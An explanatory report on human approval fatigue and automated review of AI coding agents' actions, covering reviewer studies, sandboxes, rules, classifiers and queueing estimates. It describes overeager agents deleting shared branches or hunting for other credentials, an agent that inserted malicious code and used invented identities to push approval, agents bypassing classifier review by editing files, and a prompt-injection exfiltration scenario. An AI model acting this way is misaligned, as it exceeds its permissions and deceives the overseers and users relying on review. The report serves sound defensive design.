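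The two studies differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed to the results. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants had something to refuse every two or three decisions, while the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The experiments on rare targets and unreliable alarms suggest that this alone would produce a large difference in results.

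Attention probably mattered too. Yan's participants only had to judge requests, whereas the testers were also coding, and divided attention encourages complacency. Yan's requests also described each action in plain language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved. It is easier to notice that nobody asked for a $25 lounge pass than to work out what a shell command will delete. Yan's participants had also judged examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data before they began, so they may have known what to look for.

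Session length explains only part of the difference in refusal rates. Yan's participants stopped after 18 decisions, well before the point where the testers' refusals had fallen to 5 per cent, but the testers refused only 17 per cent even early on. The testers should have refused more often given the severity of the actions, because their command was clearly dangerous, while the actions in Yan's study were often just unrequested. For example, 30 of Yan's 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would consider seriously harmful.

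Only 4 per cent of the requests in the example team's queue are harmful, so the queue is more like the testers' sessions than Yan's simulated day. If the team's reviewers see clear descriptions and do nothing else while reviewing, they should do better than 13.6 per cent, though nobody has measured how much better.

### Four hundred code reviewers over seven months

Both experiments lasted a single session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for changes over a longer period in reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review software. They studied 11,429 reviews written over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such submissions. They divided the reviews into ten groups, from earliest to latest, based on how many each person had already done.

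| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Even at the end, most reviews did not approve the code. Many reviewers left comments without deciding either way, which GitHub allows.

The rise of 14.5 points compares the two extremes. Yu and colleagues found a smaller rise between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, with approvals going from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Just over half of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28 per cent approved less often, and the rest did not change.

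The median time from code submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half, which doesn't fit a simple picture of people approving faster and faster. But this time includes the wait before someone opened the code, so we can't tell from it whether reviewers read for longer.

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for this pattern. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good, and reasonably begun to approve more of it. They may have had a growing backlog, which made code wait longer, and approved code to clear it. Or they may have become habituated and inspected code less closely. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly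 as before.

More approvals and fewer comments do not necessarily mean that reviewers have become less careful. Better code would have the same effect, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. Yu and colleagues found that the people whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most, but better code could also explain that correlation. And if reviewers had good grounds for trusting an agent, it would be reasonable for them to inspect its work a little less.

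The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. The typical submission did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't approving more because they had less to read. They also hadn't become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while approvals of agents' code rose from 30.7 per cent in January to 41.7 per cent in July. But this pattern would also be expected if the agents' code was improving and people's code wasn't.

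In a stronger check, Yu and colleagues estimated whether each reviewer with enough data approved code differently depending on the date or on the number of reviews they had already done. Approval depended on experience and hardly at all on the date, which is evidence against the idea that software updates improved the code for everyone at once. However, experience and date are hard to separate, because every reviewer gains experience as the months pass and the typical one had only 17 reviews. Teams also learn which tasks an agent handles well and how to instruct it, so an experienced reviewer may see better code without any change in the agent or in how closely the reviewer reads.

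Yu and colleagues found that people approve more and write less as they gain experience. They did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents improved. Whether these people also let more faults through is still unknown. A count of the faults later found in approved code would settle the question.

### The reasons reviewers give

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Just under half of those 107 said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

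Familiarity was the main reason interviewees paid less attention to permission requests. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring." Others said they lacked time. One said there were too many requests to go through, another that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool, and a third that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing and test the result afterwards. Some paid less attention when the agent was working in a sandbox, and 82 per cent of survey respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers were less careful than they would have been on their own machines.

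These accounts are consistent with habituation and the cry-wolf effect, but also with reviewers weighing the effort of reading against the chance of finding a problem. Several interviewees knew what they were giving up, and only fewer requests or more time would change their decision.

Most people said that they read selectively. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if reviewers read enough of every request to notice which ones need more care. In Anthropic's experiment, 86 per cent of testers did not stop a clearly dangerous command. We can't tell from self-reports whether the testers cared less than the survey respondents would have, or whether people overestimate how reliably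 a glance will alert them.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to review its actions more carefully than other developers do. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, from reading secret files to using the internet. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These totals make the habit look more general than it is, because they include developers who often did this for only one of the seven kinds. For any single kind, between 21 and 36 per cent of developers often did so.

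Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve something without close review (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of those who hadn't). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may run into more incidents, so the gap doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless. One of Salerno's interviewees said that horror stories had made them more cautious, but a team would be unwise to rely on warnings alone.

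Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of code side by side, were less likely to carelessly approve four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. They may just be more careful people, but looking at concrete changes may also make it easier to notice what an agent is about to do.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly reviewed finished code, and had the added difficulty of not having written it themselves. So they relied on shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan if the plan looked good, and that the code was correct if it passed its tests. They also skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. When the subject was unfamiliar, some just trusted the agent. One described their reaction to a library they didn't know: "I never used it, so yes you are right!"

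Reliance on plans may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans and so few individual commands. A developer who has argued with an agent about a plan may feel that the decision is already made by the time the commands appear. Relying on that earlier decision is efficient as long as the agent keeps to the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which is hard to dispute given the volume of code, but with each shortcut the reviewer answers an easier question than the one that matters.

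Even attentive people can miss an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

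The same team then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Studies this small could easily fail to detect a modest improvement in accuracy. But they suggest that reviewers miss some errors because they are reading the agent's own account and it is wrong, not because they are fatigued.

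### When people do step in

People who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

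Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. This is a fair challenge to the idea that people simply lose interest, because a developer who doesn't read the approval prompts but notices when the agent is going astray is still doing something useful.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it appears. When an agent asks before every action, its user can refuse each one and has little need to interrupt. Without those prompts, users can stop the agent only by interrupting, so the rate would rise even if they were watching no more closely than before. Users who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they still let about 91 per cent of turns run without interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development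 but barely exist anywhere else* used the same data to emphasize the opposite, that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The reasons people interrupt agents matter more than how often they do it. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the top five. That may be because dangerous actions are rare, but it means the data are weak evidence of whether people would catch one. Interruptions can also come too late. A person who stops an agent after ten minutes on the wrong approach loses only those ten minutes, but stopping it after it had deleted the example team's backups would not restore them.

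In at least one documented case, a reviewer stopped a serious attempted attack by an AI agent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents with internet access and without some safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code.

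A single refusal can't establish a refusal rate, and the maintainer's position was unlike that of most people who review agents. The maintainer was reviewing an unsolicited change from outside, whereas a developer who approves a request from their own agent has given it the task and wants it finished. In several of the cases it examined, AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant rather than on any technical barrier.

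## Deciding which actions must wait for a person

People working through a stream of approval requests miss most of the dangerous ones, so a team should send them fewer requests and choose those carefully. The team can allow other actions, confine them to a sandbox, forbid them, or send them to an automated reviewer.

### Sorting actions by three questions

A team can begin by asking whether anyone could undo the action. If an agent makes a bad edit to code under version control, which keeps earlier copies, a developer can restore the old version in minutes. Nobody can unsend an email or recover a deleted file that had no other copy. Disclosing a secret is also irreversible, as when an agent passes a password to an outside service.

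The team should then ask how much harm the action could do. The kind of action is a poor guide to this. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) points out that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A shell command is often easier to audit than a click, but it usually gives the agent more direct power over files and networks.

The last question is whether the action fits the assigned task. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents went too far. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a code project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent failed to log in to a system and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic calls such behaviour overeager, since the agent is trying to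 help. Each step looks like sensible problem-solving, so a reviewer who asks only whether it would advance the work is likely to approve it.

The team can allow an action that is easy to undo and could do little harm. It can run an action in a sandbox if the harm depends mostly on what the action can reach. It can forbid an action that none of the agent's tasks could ever require, so that reviewers don't have to decide on it. The remaining actions could do real harm but are sometimes legitimate. An automated reviewer can decide on most of these, and a person should decide on the ones that could do severe and permanent damage. Six actions from the example team show how this works.

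| Proposed action | Can anyone undo it? | Worst likely harm | Does it fit the task? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the project for a function's name | Nothing to undo | Almost none | Yes | Allow |
| Run a test script the agent has just written | Depends on what it changes | Damage to anything the script can reach | Yes | Sandbox |
| Look for other passwords after a login fails | Not once a password has leaked | Access to unrelated systems | No | Forbid |
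| Install a software package the project doesn't list | Partly | Hostile code runs on the machine | Perhaps | Automated reviewer |
| Delete a folder of old backups to free disk space | No | Loss of the only good copy | Yes, if it is the right folder | Person |
| Change the structure of the live customer database | With difficulty | Lost records or an outage | Only if the user asked for it | Person |

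A team can sometimes change the answer to the first question. Chen, Liu and colleagues recommend drafts, dry runs and recycle bins, which let an agent make progress without doing anything permanent. If the agent moved the backups to a recycle bin, a reviewer could delay the decision but would still have to make it, because the disk would stay full until someone emptied the bin.

The request also has to arrive before the agent does anything irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a request sent afterward only notifies the person, who has no control over the outcome.

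### Sandboxes

A sandbox removes more decisions from the queue than any other measure discussed here. Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside Codex's sandbox and needed no approval. At the same rate, 1,856 of the example team's 2,000 daily actions would run without anyone reviewing them, leaving 144.

In *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Anthropic describes this approach as supervising what an agent is able to do instead of what it does. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted the company's example of credentials that never enter the sandbox and so can't be stolen from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or an inventive agent. The protection doesn't depend on a person or a model recognising the danger, so it works as well on the thousandth action as on the first. Anthropic has also released its sandboxing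 code, and in *Making Claude Code more secure and autonomous with sandboxing*, Dworken and Weller-Davies invite developers of other agents to use it.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's engineers found that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Sandboxes also fail through the connections they permit, since an agent allowed to contact one approved website can still send the wrong data there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company revised its designs because of failures at trust boundaries and along permitted outgoing routes.

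According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now runs sandboxed commands without network access by default. The agent lists the sites a command needs, an automated reviewer checks the list together with the command, and any approval applies only to that command.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to automated approvals in Codex, recommends changing the sandbox's boundary when it repeatedly blocks routine work, rather than approving the same requests over and over. For example, a team could let the agent write to a particular scratch folder.

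A sandbox doesn't help when an action is meant to change something outside it. An agent can't email a customer or free space on a real disk from inside a sealed copy of the system. A sandbox also doesn't protect what the team puts inside it, so the agent can still ruin the project's own files if they are there.

### Standing rules

A standing rule seems a good answer to approval fatigue because software applies it the same way every time. Yan's experiment tested whether people write rules that settle decisions. Besides the 34 participants who decided on every action, 35 others set rules before the simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. A third group of 44 had a language model screen the actions for them.

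The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But the people who wrote them blocked about 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, 20 percentage points less than those who decided on every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Including the time spent writing rules, they took 129 seconds on average, compared with 142 for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The saving would probably grow over a longer period, since people write the rules only once.

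Participants postponed most decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two intrusive actions without affecting the task, 23 of the 35 chose "ask". This was reasonable for someone who didn't know what would come up that day. But participants then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about, or 67 per cent. People who decided on every action approved only 40 per cent of the same seven actions. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under "allow" rules, so overly permissive rules caused little of the harm.

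The gap could come partly, but not entirely, from who saw the prompts, since the people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so not been asked. Four of the 35 did not choose "ask" for spending. Even if all four would have refused the $25 airport lounge pass, 54 per cent of the group would have approved it, compared with 32 per cent of those who decided on everything. Yan also added some people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but among those recruited earlier the gap in blocking was slightly larger, at 25 points.

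The experiment can't show why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the risk. Whatever the reason, "ask" is a weaker safeguard than it looks, and a team that sets most of its rules to "ask" still has to make nearly all of its decisions.

Software developers often make the opposite mistake. Many Claude Code users, for example, have written very broad rules for what the agent may do without approval. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the share of users with a rule allowing shell commands was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, and that 5 per cent of users allowed every shell command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex without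 its safeguards.

Timing may explain much of the difference. Yan's participants wrote their rules before they saw any prompts, whereas developers often write one to get rid of a prompt that is interrupting their work. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks. A rule made during an interruption decides many future cases based on one harmless command.

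Narrow rules avoid both problems. OpenAI recommends allowing a precise command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, rather than a whole interpreter. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient while still requiring approval for new ones. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

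Software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a system that used a language model to categorise tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a rule should have covered. A rule that names an exact command avoids this error, but an agent may be able to get the same result with a different command.

### Approving a plan

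A person can also approve the agent's plan before the work begins, instead of approving each step. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes but normally can't edit the code until the user accepts the plan. The user then chooses whether to review each edit or let an automated reviewer take over. Users reject plans far more often than individual commands, so they evidently give the plans some thought.

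In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, and that having the right controls was not enough.

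Plan approval is therefore useful mainly for prevention. It lets the user correct a misunderstanding of the task before the agent acts on it. Such misunderstandings are the most common reason developers interrupt agents. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command.

Suppose a reviewer approves a reasonable plan to delete backups more than 90 days old. The agent then writes a command that takes the folder's name from a variable, but the variable contains the wrong name, so the command deletes something else. By default, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks forced deletions of this kind if it can't see what the variable contains, until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it. A team that relies on plans needs a similar check on the commands that follow, at least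 on irreversible ones.

### How automated reviewers work

The second model in Claude Code's auto mode is a classifier that decides whether to allow or block an action. Most actions never reach it. After applying any standing rules, Claude Code lets through most actions that only read information or edit files in the project folder. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests. Auto mode also suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as those for whole interpreters, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

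The version Anthropic described in March 2026 worked in two stages. A fast first stage gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. A slower second stage reasoned about only the actions the first had flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
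| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At these rates, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 169 of the example team's 1,990 harmless actions each day. The two stages together would block about 8 harmless actions and about 8 of the 10 harmful ones. About half of the blocked actions would be harmful, compared with one in 25 in the team's existing queue. But the 17 per cent miss rate is based on only nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Another company's agents may also behave differently, and Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model.

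In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The current documentation is stricter and requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Telling the agent it may overwrite history isn't enough unless the user also names the branch.

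When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so after a false alarm the agent usually tries again without the user having to do anything. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after repeated blocks, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

These rare prompts ought to get more attention than routine ones, since each follows repeated refusals. But Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about their systems. A user who has learned this may assume the next block is also a mistake, and the cry-wolf effect could return on a smaller scale.

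Results from Yan's third group give some reason for caution about how much screening helps the human reviewer. The language model let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10 to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Those seven made up 70 per cent of what these participants saw, compared with 39 per cent for the group that saw all 18 actions. Yet they blocked only 54 per cent of the overreaching actions, while the group that saw everything blocked 60 per cent. Screening saved each participant eight decisions but didn't make them stricter. Both groups had short sessions with plenty to refuse, so the result is weak evidence about a long queue in which harmful requests are rare.

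OpenAI describes Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer can see the results of the agent's earlier steps and can look up missing facts. This gives it more information but also exposes it to any hostile text in those results. If the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last fifty, Codex stops the agent's current turn. The user can approve a refused action for one more attempt, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse it.

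Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3 per cent of invented overeager actions and approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Some of those users may have approved requests without reading them, so Auto-review may have been right to refuse a few of the remaining 0.9 per cent. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the agent found a safer way forward after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At that rate, the example team's agents would stop to ask a person less than once a day.

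### Objections to automated review

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, the best-known figure in its favour, while paid testers refused 13.6 per cent. Willison, writing the day after the announcement, accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts but pointed out that 11 per cent of the commands (116 of 1,053) would still have run.

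Adding a person would not have helped much. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 89.6 per cent. If the testers had been as likely to refuse these commands as any others, they would have refused about 16. So the commands that got past the classifier also seem to have been harder for people to spot. Someone who read every command carefully might have caught more of them.

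Anthropic ran or commissioned most of the tests it cites, and Willison asked for more independent confirmation, especially on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review on. But when Claude Code ran without permission checks, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so the test could show little about what auto mode added. It shows more about Codex, where 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded with full access, and the sandbox and Auto-review together prevented about 70 per cent of those.

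Willison also described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In it, a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package before testing, and the second package secretly sends out all the data it can reach. Each command looks like an ordinary part of the job. He concluded that he should find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which is an argument for sandboxes over reviewers of any kind.

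Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped Anthropic look for weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed in a set Anthropic had never seen, but it missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to attacks it hadn't seen, so this is better evidence of real improvement than a test on familiar attacks would be.

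Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model judge how much harm each contained. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and developers working on live systems may prefer manual approval because mistakes there do more damage. They would then have more serious accidents even if they reviewed actions just as well. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show the overall rate of harm in either mode.

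An independent test produced much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 infrastructure tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the unsafe actions. More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier did not review. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often achieved the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70 per cent of the unsafe ones and blocked 32 per cent of the safe ones.

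Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so their 81 per cent miss rate is not an estimate for ordinary work. They also tested the version available in early April, before Anthropic announced the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks. The coverage gap they found still matters because auto mode continues to approve most edits in the project folder without review. Those edits are easy to undo if the folder holds only code under version control. If it also holds files that control live servers, the team should protect those files separately.

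Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. A team can use auto mode for most work and add "ask" rules, which force a prompt even in auto mode, for commands that affect those systems. But the rules match the text of a command, so an agent that reaches the same system another way may not trigger one. A stricter safeguard is to give the agent no credentials for the live systems, so that a change can't go ahead until a person supplies them.

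## Working out how many requests a reviewer can handle

After a team has allowed, sandboxed or forbidden every action it can, some actions still have to go to a person. The team's screen, meaning the rules and models that pick actions for review, determines how many. A stricter screen sends reviewers more of the harmful actions but also takes more of their time. Suppose the example team is replacing its current rules and can choose between two screens.

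| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged (of 10) | 90%, or 9 | 95%, or 9.5 on average |
| Harmless actions flagged (of 1,990) | 5%, or about 100 | 20%, or 398 |
| Requests a day | about 109 | about 408 |
| Share of requests worth refusing | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Time needed at two minutes each | 3.6 hours | 13.6 hours |
| Utilisation | 23% | 85% |

Utilisation is the share of the reviewers' available time, here 16 hours a day, that the queue takes up.

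Screen B lets one harmful action past every two days, compared with one a day for Screen A, but a flagged action still runs if the reviewer approves it. Screen A flags 9 harmful actions a day and Screen B flags 9.5, so B stops more harm only if the share that reviewers refuse is above 9 ÷ 9.5, or about 95 per cent, of the share they refuse under A. Reviewers who refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests under A would have to refuse more than 85 per cent under B, while reading nearly four times as many requests.

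Screen B's 299 extra requests a day include one more harmful action every two days. Finding each one would take reviewers about 20 hours of careful reading, even if they never missed any.

### Why most requests are harmless

The share of requests worth refusing depends on the base rate (b), the share of harmful actions that the screen flags (s) and the share of harmless actions that it flags (f).

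Share worth refusing = s × b ÷ [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

With a base rate of 0.5 per cent, if Screen A flagged every harmful action, the share of requests worth refusing would rise only from 8.3 to 9.1 per cent. Flagging half as many harmless actions instead would raise it to 15 per cent. For half of the requests to be worth refusing, the screen could flag only about one in 220 harmless actions. In 1999 the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection systems, which monitor computer networks for attacks. He concluded that they were limited mainly by their ability to suppress false alarms, not their ability to recognise attacks.

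A lower base rate makes the problem worse. If the rate were 0.07 per cent, as in OpenAI's snapshot of its own coding agents, only about one in 80 of Screen A's requests would be worth refusing.

Serious incidents are even rarer among the alerts in security operations centres, where analysts check alarms about possible attacks on an organisation's network. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, along with 11 recorded successful attacks from the same period. That is about ten million alerts for each successful attack, although one attack can set off many alerts and analysts also want to know about failed attempts.

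For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. The 99 per cent in the title is one analyst's estimate. A survey participant also reported that one in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, but another put it at 50 in 200. Most of those surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and that the number of alerts was overwhelming. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners did not consider false alarms a significant problem.

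Some of this disagreement may come from what people count as false. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that many alarms were "benign triggers", where the rule matches what it was written to match but the activity is legitimate. One company set off an alarm every time it sold a product called a drop table, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. An agent that deletes temporary files every night would trip a rule about deletions in the same way. To avoid this, somebody has to give the screen a list of temporary folders and keep it up to date. One security team was puzzled by a surge in network traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new tool without telling anyone.

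Analysts can also ignore a correct alarm. In 2013 attackers installed malware on the network of the US retailer Target to steal customers' card details. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target's new detection software raised an alarm and a security team in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

A higher share of false alarms may not always make people miss more true ones. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants judged whether simulated alarms were true or false. False alarms made up 50 per cent of the alarms for one group and 86 per cent for the other. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they recognised. Precision, the share of alarms labelled true that really were true, was 47 per cent lower in the group with more false alarms. But the higher share of false alarms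 could explain that drop even if both groups judged alarms equally well. For example, people who recognise 80 per cent of true alarms and wrongly accept 20 per cent of false ones would have a precision of 80 per cent in the first group and 39 per cent in the second.

Even in the harder condition, about one alarm in seven was true, compared with one request in 12 under Screen A and one in 43 under Screen B, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers would maintain their catch rate under Screen B. It does suggest they might need more time, because the group with more false alarms took 40 per cent longer. If reviews under Screen B took 40 per cent longer than two minutes, the team would need 19 hours of review a day but have only 16.

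Accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent tasks, cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, the first needed human review in 39.2 per cent of cases and the second in 29.6 per cent. The second was presumably better at identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong. A team choosing a screen should therefore run it on a sample of past actions and count the review requests it generates.

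### How long a request waits

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how long an agent will wait for a decision. If λ requests arrive each minute, each takes s minutes to review and k reviewers share them, utilisation is:

ρ = λ × s ÷ k

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) studies systems that pass uncertain decisions to experts. It uses the same ratio and requires ρ to stay below 1. Above 1, requests arrive faster than people can review them. If the example team sent all 2,000 daily actions for review, ρ would be 4.2, and the reviewers would have 1,520 requests left after the first day and 7,600 after the fifth.

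A backlog like this can also lead to more requests. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a team of people and agents in which unanswered questions carry over to the next work period. The agents ask more questions as the project accumulates technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make later work harder.

Requests also wait when utilisation is well below 1, because several may arrive close together or one may take a long time. A rule called Little's law connects the number of open requests with the time each one spends in the system:

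L = λ × W

Little's law, L = λW, relates the average number of requests waiting or under review (L) to their arrival rate (λ) and the average time from arrival to decision (W). It applies to any pattern of arrivals as long as the backlog isn't steadily growing. A team can use it to estimate W without timing individual requests. About 51 requests an hour arrive under Screen B, so if the team checks the queue at random moments and finds an average of 11 open requests, the average time from arrival to decision is about 13 minutes.

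To predict the wait before the queue exists, the team needs further assumptions. The simplest version supposes that requests arrive at random, that they are split evenly between reviewers who each keep a separate queue, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. A new request then finds an average of L requests ahead of it. Each of those takes s minutes, and the new request takes s minutes as well, so W = s + L × s. For a single reviewer λ × s equals ρ, so replacing L with λ × W gives W = s ÷ (1 − ρ). Subtracting the request's own review leaves the mean wait:

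Mean wait = s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

| Reviewers' utilisation | Mean wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 23% (Screen A) | 0.6 minutes |
| 42% (the team's current 200 requests) | 1.4 minutes |
| 85% (Screen B) | 11 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |

As reviewers get busier, the wait grows slowly at first and then very quickly, because the formula divides by 1 − ρ, the reviewers' spare time. When reviewers go from 85 to 95 per cent busy, they do only 12 per cent more work, but the wait more than triples. Between them, agents would spend about 90 hours a day paused for waiting and review under Screen B, and 5 under Screen A.

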